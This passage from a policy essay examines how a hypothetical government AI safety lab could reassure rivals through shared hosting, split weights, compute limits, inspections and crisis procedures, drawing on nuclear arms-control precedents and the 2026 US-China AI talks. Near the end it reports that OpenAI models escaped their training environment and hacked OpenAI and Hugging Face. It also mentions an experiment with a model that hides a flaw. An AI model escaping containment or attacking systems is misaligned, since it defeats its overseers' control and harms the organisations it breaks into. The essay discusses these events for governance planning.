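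| Who can withdraw | Staff can resign | Any ally, with its money and chips | Any member, after notice | Any member, with whatever its staff have learned |
| What the host could seize | It already has everything | Chips on its soil and any complete copy of the weights | The same, but it may have little use for them | The same, but the rival would know at once |

Hiring foreigners is the cheapest option and gives them the least power. Suppose 40 of the invented lab's 400 staff are foreign, and a secret project needs 20 people. The host would pick only its own citizens, though a random choice would have an 88% chance of including at least one foreigner.

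How much the foreign staff can witness depends on which jobs they hold. If one of them is always on duty in the team that assigns work to the chips, the host can't easily start a large run without a foreign witness. Like a visiting observer, that witness would still miss somebody copying the model weights. The host's secrecy laws might also make it a crime to tell anyone what they saw, so the foreign staff would need a written right to report certain things to their own governments.

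### What the published proposals are for

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project that would do only safety research. It would have plenty of computing power but would get advanced models through agreements with the companies that make them.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. As in Miotti's *Taking control*, everyone else would have to keep training runs below 10^24 FLOP. The consortium would first try to match existing models with designs it could prove safe, and build more capable ones only if that worked. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to this limit.

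The other two proposals are for building the most capable AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a plan called "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

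| Proposal | Main purpose | Place for a rival such as China | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Safety research | Perhaps later, as membership widens | Left open |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Safe designs, then more capable AI | A possible founder, with the United States | The member states |
| Belfield | The most capable AI | None | The US government, after consulting its partners |
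| Forethought | AGI, then superintelligence | May join later and buy votes | Weighted voting, with 52% for the United States |

A rival might find the last two more alarming than the invented lab. MacAskill wants the project to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively ahead of everyone else. A safety lab could still use his voting rules and safeguards without adopting that aim.

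### Allies as witnesses, and as a bloc

Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten a rival less than a purely national one. Its managers would have to tell the partners when a large training run was due, how long it would last, and what compute and data it would use. The project could share some of that information with the rival. A single leader could not easily prepare a surprise attack using AI, because allied governments and companies would have to go along with it. The more the partners spent on the joint project, the less likely any of them would be to have a secret project of similar size.

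Belfield's plan gives the allies little power. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies, and the US government would make the decisions. Allies that disagreed could complain or leave. He prefers to compare the project to the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, a military comparison that will not reassure China. The partnership would also help keep the best chips out of China. Belfield accepts that adversaries could feel threatened, but he hopes the project would become a place where they could carry out inspections and verification.

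Whether allies make good witnesses depends on how often they disagree with the host. Suppose the host secretly gives a model to its armed forces, and each of three allies has a 40% chance of finding out and objecting in public. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one ally objects is 78%. But if half the time all three would approve of the diversion and keep quiet, the chance falls to 39%, and adding more such allies could not raise it above 50%.

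Allies can keep a plan for war secret. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt and hid the plan from the United States. But an ally can also refuse publicly to take part, as Turkey's parliament did in March 2003 when it would not let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The invasion went ahead by another route.

An ally's formal veto may also be worth little if the ally shares the host's aims. Britain had a formal veto over the use of the atomic bomb, although Belfield writes that the Manhattan Project gave allies no part in its decisions. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. In 1946 an American law cut Britain off from most of the research, and in 1948 Britain gave up the veto.

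Hosting the lab with allies offers some protection against one government changing its mind, but hardly any against a decision by the whole alliance. If a rival fears the alliance, it will see the shared lab as a bloc pooling its money, chips and researchers. To reassure the rival, the hypothetical lab's government should choose partners that have publicly opposed it on military questions, or that are on good terms with the rival.

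### Votes, switches and split weights

MacAskill's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules on training. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

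Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone with its 52% share. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. If every share carried a vote and all the later members were opposed, the United States would need all eight other founders, whose combined 15% would bring the total to 67%.

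The major decisions include when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not whether to start a training run. The partners would have a say over military use if the rules counted it as deployment. For a safety lab, the founding treaty should either name any transfer to armed forces or intelligence services as a major decision or forbid it.

The plan takes its name from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. It needed another 12.5% to pass important decisions, which required some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days on matters such as budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly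 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

Intelsat worked well as a partnership, and its satellites covered every continent within five years. But it did not reassure the Soviet Union, which set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's voting rules also did not restrain anyone's armed forces, because they built separate satellites. Voting rules at the invented lab would likewise not restrain the host if it trained its military AI in another building.

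Votes matter only if the host obeys them, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States. Leaders of all nine founding states would have "kill switches" to shut the data centres down. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founding states, at least six of which would have to agree to decrypt them.

Splitting the weights protects a stored model much better than one in use. While a model is training or answering questions, the chips need its weights in usable form, and the host's guards control the building. A host that planned ahead could also have its engineers disconnect any kill switches first.

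Belfield describes a stronger version, in which the chips would start a large run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic signature. The invented lab's partners could make each approval expire after a week. If the host then threw them out, it could perform at most 1.2 × 10^25 operations before the chips stopped, or 12% of the lab's declared limit. The lock would have to be built into the chips, and engineers are still developing the technology. A determined host might also be able to break the lock.

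The chips could be divided among countries with today's equipment. If three countries each hosted a third of the 50,000, a host that seized its share would need 174 days for a run of 10^26 operations, compared with 58 days on all the chips. Research would be slower because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train this way. He prefers one site, partly because several are harder to secure and monitor. The delay matters less to a safety lab that has promised not to race, and the lab could avoid most of it by running separate experiments at each site.

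Hosts sometimes seize shared equipment. In March 2022 Russia refused to launch 36 satellites for OneWeb, a communications company partly owned by the British government, unless Britain sold its stake and OneWeb promised that the armed forces would not use the network. OneWeb refused, and Russia kept the satellites.

### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge designs

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed by treaty to enrich uranium together. Their company, Urenco, is the closest precedent for sharing a technology that could also make weapons. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and German power companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must decide unanimously. The treaty forbids Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

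The partners have used their power, as when the Dutch parliament held up a contract to supply Brazil in the late 1970s while it pressed for stronger safeguards. The rules have even restrained the United States, where Urenco opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010. The American government needs tritium, a form of hydrogen, for its nuclear warheads, and makes it in a civilian power reactor. It has long held that it can't use Urenco's uranium to make tritium there, because the uranium came with a promise of peaceful use.

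This is good evidence that a partnership can stop a powerful host from diverting what the partnership makes. But the United States could keep the promise without giving up much, since it had other uranium. Officials can also track uranium by weight and origin, whereas someone could copy a model without leaving anything missing for them to notice.

Urenco was much worse at preventing theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined one of its Dutch subcontractors in 1972. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. His employer moved him to less sensitive work after the authorities became suspicious, but nobody arrested him, and he left for Pakistan in December 1975. Pakistan used the designs to build its enrichment programme. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and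 the first centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant were based on it.

Khan worked for a contractor, not for Urenco itself. Every partner brings its own contractors, translators and security checks, so a thief can go through whichever partner has the weakest security. Pakistan needed years to turn the stolen centrifuge drawings into working machines, while a thief with a model's weights could use them the same day. The risk of theft is the strongest argument against having many partners in a lab that trains dangerous models on purpose.

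The invented lab should therefore share decisions more widely than it shares access. Partner governments could vote on every large run and see the record of jobs, but none of their staff could copy a model.

### Europe's shared lab

On 2 December 2026 seven European states launched a shared AI research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, lists the states as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The lab will combine public computing capacity with private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it will be non-profit and that private backers have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab has more than €1 billion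 in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI will have many of the insiders that Belfield values. Seven governments, the Commission and private funders are involved, so no single minister could easily repurpose the lab in secret. But its founders want it to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, not to reassure either country. At the same Paris summit, President Macron said of AI that "we can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). A Chinese or American official could reasonably see EFAI as a third competitor.

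Other European plans have the same aim. Germany put €125 million into a programme to create frontier AI labs in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) described plans for a non-profit European lab that still had no settled funding, location or leader. Not every supporter would keep such a lab away from defence. *Frontier AI Initiative*, advice on the European plans from the think tank CFG, lists reliable defence systems among the things that depend on trustworthy AI.

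Countries outside the two leading powers can contribute to a shared lab. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford University, proposes that these "bridge powers" pool their data and the first, most expensive stage of training. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. If EFAI succeeds, it could be a useful partner for the invented lab, because it would have enough expertise to recognise a suspicious training run and some reason to report it if it were American or Chinese.

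### Neutral ground and the CERN model

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting their consortium somewhere like Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. A neutral host probably has no frontier AI programme of its own, so it would gain less from seizing the lab.

The usual model is CERN, on the border between Switzerland and France. Its 1953 convention says CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council. Under an agreement with the Swiss government, officials may not enter CERN's Swiss premises without permission.

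CERN has kept to its civilian purpose for more than 70 years, though governments have had little reason to interfere. Its accelerators are of almost no use in war, and anything useful would be in its published papers anyway. Belfield thinks this makes CERN a poor guide to AI, which has far greater military value. The invented lab could copy CERN's ban on military work, but not its full duty to publish, because some of the lab's results would show others how to build dangerous models. Without open publication, the lab would lack much of what makes CERN's ban believable to outsiders.

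CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, but its cooperation with Russia ended during the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 its council suspended Russia's observer status. The cooperation agreement ended on 30 November 2024, which affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutes, although some could stay at CERN by joining an institute outside Russia. CERN kept its agreement with an international research centre near Moscow.

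The council had understandable reasons, but a shared AI lab that did the same would shut the rival out during a crisis, when the rival most needs to know what the lab is doing. The hypothetical lab's treaty should let members suspend joint experiments after an invasion without ending the rival's right to see the record of training runs.

Other states may also doubt the host's neutrality. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions in 2022, Russia said that it no longer considered the country neutral. Yet Switzerland is still outside the EU, and a Swiss expert quoted by Swissinfo fears that the bloc might exclude the country from its AI projects on geopolitical grounds, as it already excludes non-members from some strategic work.

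A neutral site also depends on imported chips. Even the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", for which it opened a €30 billion call in July, will use American chips, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have capped AI chip exports to most countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, but it withdrew the rule that May, before the caps took effect. China would have to assume that Washington could block new chips at any time and leave a neutral lab with obsolete equipment.

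### Letting the rival in

If the rival's engineers helped run the lab, they would be the best witnesses because, unlike allies, they would have a strong motive to report a diversion. The drawback is that they would also want to copy the models.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows that rivals can build something together. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The idea grew out of a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the members signed the present agreement in 2006. They may use what they gain from it only for peaceful purposes. Each member contributes mostly finished parts, so no single country makes the whole machine. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine, including a large magnet from St Petersburg that reached the site in early 2023.

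ITER has survived partly because a fusion reactor is useful to everyone and poses no near-term threat. A member that left would have to leave most of the machine behind, whereas a member that left an AI lab could take a model with it. ITER is also extremely slow. In 2006 its members expected it to start operating in 2016, and they now plan to begin research in 2034. An AI safety lab with a delay like that would be studying obsolete models.

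Belfield thinks a joint US-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage would be too high. American politics would be another obstacle. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special approval, and AI is more sensitive than most space science.

A state could include the rival in a more modest way. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop tests for dangerous behaviour without access to a model's weights. Those who study a model's inner workings need weights, but often not those of the latest model. The invented lab could therefore set aside 1,000 of its chips for a joint group that works on models anyone can download. Those chips would take 29 days to complete a run of 10^24 operations, which is enough for useful experiments but far too little to threaten anyone.

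A joint group like this would reveal nothing about the other 49,000 chips, but it would give the two countries' researchers a reason to talk regularly, and each side might notice if the other suddenly stopped coming. To learn about the rest of the lab, the rival could have a permanent representative in the room where staff assign jobs to the chips.

The rival should not have a veto over the lab's research. It could use one to delay safety work, either to slow the host down or to win concessions on something else, and the host would soon stop seeking its approval. A right to observe the lab and report on it gives the rival most of the reassurance without the power to block research.

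### The five questions

Sharing the lab would greatly hinder a hostile government if partners controlled some of the chips and had to approve each large run. It would do little to hinder a government whose partners were close allies without votes, or one that had another lab. Sharing would also slow an honest government's decisions and raise the risk of theft.

Partners who share a lab can check what happens there every day, which visiting observers cannot do. The rival benefits only if it is a partner or trusts one. China would learn something from a lab that the United States ran with Singapore, but much less from one that the United States ran with Britain and Australia.

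Sharing the lab would reveal more than any other measure, because partner staff would learn how it trains its models. A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs shows how far one person can spread sensitive technical knowledge. Denying partner staff access to the model weights would reduce the risk, but they would still take home what they had learned about training methods.

A partner's engineer who was on duty when a forbidden training run started could expose it within hours. But the partners might never discover a secret copy of the weights, whatever the treaty said about splitting them.

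The rival usually learns when a partnership ends. Partners can leave in protest, as the Russian company at Fordow did after Iran resumed enrichment there. But partners who leave can no longer observe the lab, and the host keeps all the chips in its territory. Dividing the chips among several countries would leave the host with fewer, which would at least give the rival more time to respond.

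## Combining the measures: order, reciprocity, breaches and exit

A limit on training compute means little unless someone counts the chips, and a visitor who finds a large training run can't call it a breach unless the lab had promised not to do one. The hypothetical lab's government therefore needs several measures at once. It also has to decide which to offer first, what to ask for in return, and what everyone will do if something goes wrong.

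### What each measure needs from the others

Run 12, the lab's experiment with a model that hides a flaw, shows how a published plan and a visit support each other. The plan lists the run at 10,000 chips for 23 days, which a reader abroad cannot confirm. Visiting observers can check it by asking what randomly chosen chips were doing during that period. About one answer in five should be Run 12, because its declared size is a fifth of the lab's chips. If two in five are Run 12, the run was twice its declared size. Without the plan, observers would have no declared figure to compare the answers with.

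A compute limit depends even more on checks. The government can offer a limit of 10^26 operations with monthly visits, but it should not announce the stricter limit of 10^25 until it has divided the chips so that no more than 7,900 can train one model.

The package also needs partners or staff who are free to report that a model has been copied, because observers and meters would miss it. It needs a national register of large clusters too, because without one a rival should discount all the other measures.

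Measures can also be more dangerous in combination. A published plan gives the month of a training run, a register of power connections identifies the transformers, and a regular visitor knows when the guards change. A saboteur with all three could choose where and when to attack. The government should give exact dates and meter readings only to neutral inspectors, who would tell the rival whether these match the declaration.

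### Osgood's unilateral steps

Negotiating all these measures as a treaty could take years. The first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces took nine. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start without a treaty, later known as GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction).

One state announces a series of small conciliatory steps and explains why it is taking them. It carries out each step on the promised date, whether or not the other side has responded, and invites a response without dictating what it should be. The other side must be able to see each step, and no step may leave the first state unable to defend itself. If the other side responds, the first state takes bigger steps. If the other side takes advantage, the first state resists that particular act and keeps the offer open.

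President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within ten days the American and Soviet governments agreed on a hotline, and within two months they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Kennedy had given up little, since American scientists had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before.

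The obvious objection is that the rival may take the concession and give nothing in return. This happened to Mikhail Gorbachev, who stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration thought the offer was propaganda and carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

Osgood's defence was that the early steps should be small enough for a state to bear the loss if its rival did not reciprocate. Suppose, with invented values, that the lab's government gains 10 from mutual restraint, loses 1 by publishing its plans and loses 6 by dividing its chips. Publishing is worthwhile if the rival is more than 10% likely to reciprocate, but dividing the chips requires a chance above 60%. At 50%, the government should only publish. If a willing rival would respond to publication 80% of the time and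 an unwilling one 20% of the time, a response raises the estimated chance that the rival is willing to 80%, and the government can go on to divide the chips. If the rival does not respond, the estimate falls to 20% and the government should stop, having lost only 1.

Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* applies similar reasoning to Washington and Beijing. It favours steps that have relatively few domestic drawbacks and suit the priorities of the state taking them. Such steps are easier to justify at home, but a hostile government may also find them easy to take. Publishing real results from every large run would burden such a government more than issuing another statement of principle.

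The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 are the best example of unilateral steps that worked. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and President Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. Together the two sides withdrew many thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty.

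Both governments wanted these cuts anyway. The Soviet Union was breaking up and Moscow was anxious to collect warheads from the other republics, while Washington no longer had much use for nuclear artillery in Germany. The promises came without inspections, so when American officials later accused Russia of keeping some warheads it had promised to eliminate, they had no agreed way to check. Outsiders can still only estimate how many tactical weapons Russia has. Parallel promises are a quick way to begin, but the lab's government should add checks while relations are still good.

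### A timetable for the invented lab

A government that made up its mind in December 2026 could follow the dates below. It would announce the whole series at the start.

| Date | What the lab's government does | What it asks of the rival | Sign of failure | When to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February 2027 | Declares the limit of 10^26 and publishes plans for large runs | Name an office to receive notices | Reports come late or without figures | Only if publication helps someone attack the lab |
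| 1 May 2027 | Lets neutral inspectors count chips and read meters every month; registers other large clusters | Promise not to attack listed sites, and list its own | Missing chips, or a list that omits a known site | If the register leaks |
| 1 September 2027 | Hosts two visits that include the rival's officials | Nothing for these two; equal access before a third | Visitors ask about guards rather than experiments | If no return visit follows within six months |
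| 1 March 2028 | Divides the chips and lowers the limit to 10^25 per model | Accept a checked limit on its own state-run training | Researchers move their large runs to a company | If the rival still has no limit after a year |
| 1 January 2029 | Moves two-thirds of the chips to two partner countries, which must approve large runs | Give foreign partners similar control over a lab of its own | Partners approve every run without reading the plan | If a partner cannot protect the weights |

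The government can withdraw from the early steps in days. Bringing chips home from two countries could take a year, so hosting comes last.

A government that stops the process should usually take no new steps rather than undo earlier ones. If the rival never returns the visits, the government can admit only neutral scientists and keep publishing. Cancelling everything would save little and would look like a refusal, which rivals read as a sign of guilt. The fourth step is an exception because it burdens honest researchers every day. If the rival accepts no limit by March 2029, the government could announce, with the usual year's notice, that the lab will return to 10^26.

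The rival does not have to make matching commitments, and could not if it had no safety lab of its own. The request for a promise not to attack is modelled on a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan that protects each other's nuclear installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of the sites every 1 January since 1992, including in January 2026, less than eight months after they bombed each other's air bases. Nobody verifies the lists. But such a promise addresses the lab's worry that a register of sites is also a list of targets, and a rival gives up nothing by making it unless it was planning an attack.

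Reassurance would build slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. The example has 100 peaceful and 100 hostile labs, so the rival initially sees a 50% chance that a given lab is hostile.

| After the step of | Peaceful labs still taking part | Hostile labs still taking part | Chance that a participating lab is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2027 | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| May 2027 | 88 | 65 | 42% |
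| September 2027 | 80 | 35 | 30% |
| March 2028 | 70 | 14 | 17% |
| January 2029 | 60 | 6 | 9% |

Most of the fall comes after September 2027, so a government that judged publication a failure and stopped there would have misunderstood the purpose of publication. The later figures assume that the national register makes a second site hard to hide. If it does not, and 60 of the hostile labs stay to the end because their real work is elsewhere, the last figure is 50% and two years of effort have achieved nothing.

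### Five hard moments

The two governments should agree on procedures before they need them. In the table, "umpire" means the official from a third country who settles disputes about the observers' reports.

| Event | Who must be told | Deadline | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental overshoot | The umpire and the rival's contact office | 24 hours after discovery | Job log, meter readings, and a fingerprint of the last saved copy below the limit |
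| Disputed finding | The umpire and both governments | 48 hours after the observers raise it | Untouched records for the chips and hours in question |
| Planned rise in the limit | The rival, the umpire and the lab's own legislature, on the same day | One year ahead | Smaller experiments that failed, and a check that the lab kept to the old limit |
| Change of government | The umpire, the partners and the rival | 30 days after the new government takes office | Chip count and model fingerprints taken just before the handover |
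| Military request to use the model | The umpire; the rival too if the government intends to agree | 72 hours after the request; 30 days before any transfer | The written request and the record of who has used the weights |

At full speed, the lab adds 1.7% of its 10^26 limit every day, so a day's delay in reporting an overshoot does little harm. An alarm at 90% of the limit would go off on day 52 and give staff nearly six days to stop. If they don't stop in time, the lab should go back to the last copy saved below the limit and delete the later ones in front of observers. The lab would then lose whatever it gained by exceeding the limit, unless it has hidden a copy. If the overshoot was an accident, that would be only a few days' work. The umpire should publish every overshoot, however small, because three small accidents in a year would be informative.

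Suppose observers think the lab described a job falsely. The lab gets a week to explain, and the umpire gets two more to decide. If the job continued on all the chips for those three weeks, it could add 3.6 × 10^25 operations, over a third of the limit, so it should pause or continue on no more than 7,900 chips. If the umpire finds for the lab, the job will have lost at most three weeks. Disputes without an umpire can last much longer. The United States first told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a new Russian cruise missile broke the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two were still arguing when the treaty ended in 2019.

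During the year's notice before a planned rise in its declared limit, the lab should not install extra chips or connect existing ones, because it could otherwise prepare a forbidden run. The rival may comment on the reasons for the rise, and the lab must answer in writing. If the reason is that companies now train much larger models, the rival can check that for itself.

**A change of government.** A new government may not know what its predecessor promised. The promises should continue automatically unless the new government gives notice, and observers should make an extra visit before the handover so that everyone knows which promises the new ministers are inheriting. Review dates should fall at least six months after a scheduled election. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, was due to expire on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after President Biden took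 office. He and Putin extended it on 3 February.

A defence ministry might ask to use the lab's model to find weaknesses in its own networks. The lab should refuse and suggest a company's model instead. If the ministry insists on the lab's model, the rival will want to know why. But if every request were reported to the rival, ministers would learn to ask by telephone to avoid a written record. The umpire should therefore see all written requests, while the rival should see only those the government intends to grant, plus a yearly count of the rest.

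The understanding Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 would not prevent such a transfer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". An army could take the lab's model, use it to plan an operation, have an officer approve the plan, and still follow that rule. A government at war would probably not wait 30 days. The rival should expect to learn of a wartime transfer only if somebody at the lab reports it.

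### How New START and Open Skies came apart

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections ended well before the limits did. Both governments halted them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, which the treaty has no provision for, but promised to stay within the limits. The United States then stopped sending Russia its own data. By early 2025 American officials could say only that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and might have gone slightly over it for part of the previous year.

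In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" deal that would include China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would respect the old limits as long as Washington did.

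AP points out that China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Trump has described China's reply as an offer to stop building if the United States gives up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A rival with far fewer chips than the lab's country could make a similar demand.

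Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. The statement also contained no steps towards new limits.

A promise to observe a nuclear limit after it lapses still has some value because satellites can count silos and submarines. They cannot count operations on a chip, so a compute limit would lose most of its value as soon as the checks stopped. The lab's government should commit to keeping the checks for at least as long as the limit, and it should define "suspension".

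The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed types of camera over one another's territory. Members made more than 1,500 flights after it came into force in 2002. Russia later restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and near its border with Georgia. The United States responded with its own restrictions, to no effect, and left in November 2020. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share their pictures with the United States, was not satisfied with their answers, and left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force, but without its two most important members.

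The lab could face the same problem if the rival thought partners were sharing its data with a government that had stopped sharing its own. The agreement should therefore specify who may see each record after a member leaves.

A six-month notice period for withdrawal, as in the Open Skies Treaty, would work for the lab if observers stayed until the last day and the chips stayed divided. In six months, the lab could use about 5 × 10^25 operations to train one model on 7,900 connected chips, or more than 3 × 10^26 if all 50,000 were connected.

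### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China now have a forum where they could discuss such a lab. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it in New York (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) describes an American proposal for a way the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

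Trump and Xi met in Washington days later. Their governments agreed to establish a continuing dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

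It is less clear whether the November round took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and ten days later he reported the understanding about humans in military decisions. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as scheduled for November. On the public evidence, the new dialogue has held one session, in September, and the two presidents have since discussed AI in person. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

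State labs and limits on training do not appear on any published agenda. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects for the US-China AI talks in November: how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control.

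Outside experts mostly want the talks to start with something easier. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests starting with misuse by non-state groups, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that government specialists exchange information regularly without trading concessions, and leave restrictions until they have built some trust. The Center for American Progress warns that key groups may not work on slowing AI development until one of the governments calls it a priority or at least a possibility.

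In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. President Trump has refused to slow development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, and when he agreed to the alert system he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. A channel for talks between two governments fits this position because it limits neither of them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quotes Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He is therefore unlikely to volunteer a compute limit on the lab, even though that would not need global rules either.

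In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that the September steps are confidence-building measures that could reduce the risk of accidental escalation, not arms control. They include no verification or enforcement, and they change neither side's pace of development nor the balance between them. Her view seems right, but the channel is still far from answering a rival's doubts about a lab. Beijing would learn from an alert that something had gone wrong, but not what the lab had been training before that, or why.

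The channel could still help the lab. According to the German Marshall Fund, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked both OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A lab that trains dangerous models on purpose is unusually likely to have such an accident, and a rival that traced the intrusion to a government building might take it for an attack. The lab's government could offer to report any escape through the channel within 24 hours, and to use the same channel to report when the lab exceeds its compute limit. It could also propose a modest addition to the agenda, that each government name any state laboratory that trains its own advanced models.

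Other US-China channels have stopped when relations worsened. The two countries last discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, the Arms Control Association reports. China also cancelled a round of the two countries' military maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and those talks did not resume until April 2024. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* cites the maritime talks in arguing that such channels can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

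The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because China's commerce ministry places it within the trade consultations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. If a quarrel over tariffs or chips ended the consultations, the AI talks might end with them. Technical staff should therefore handle the lab's notices and visits on a separate schedule, and keep working when ministers are not speaking.
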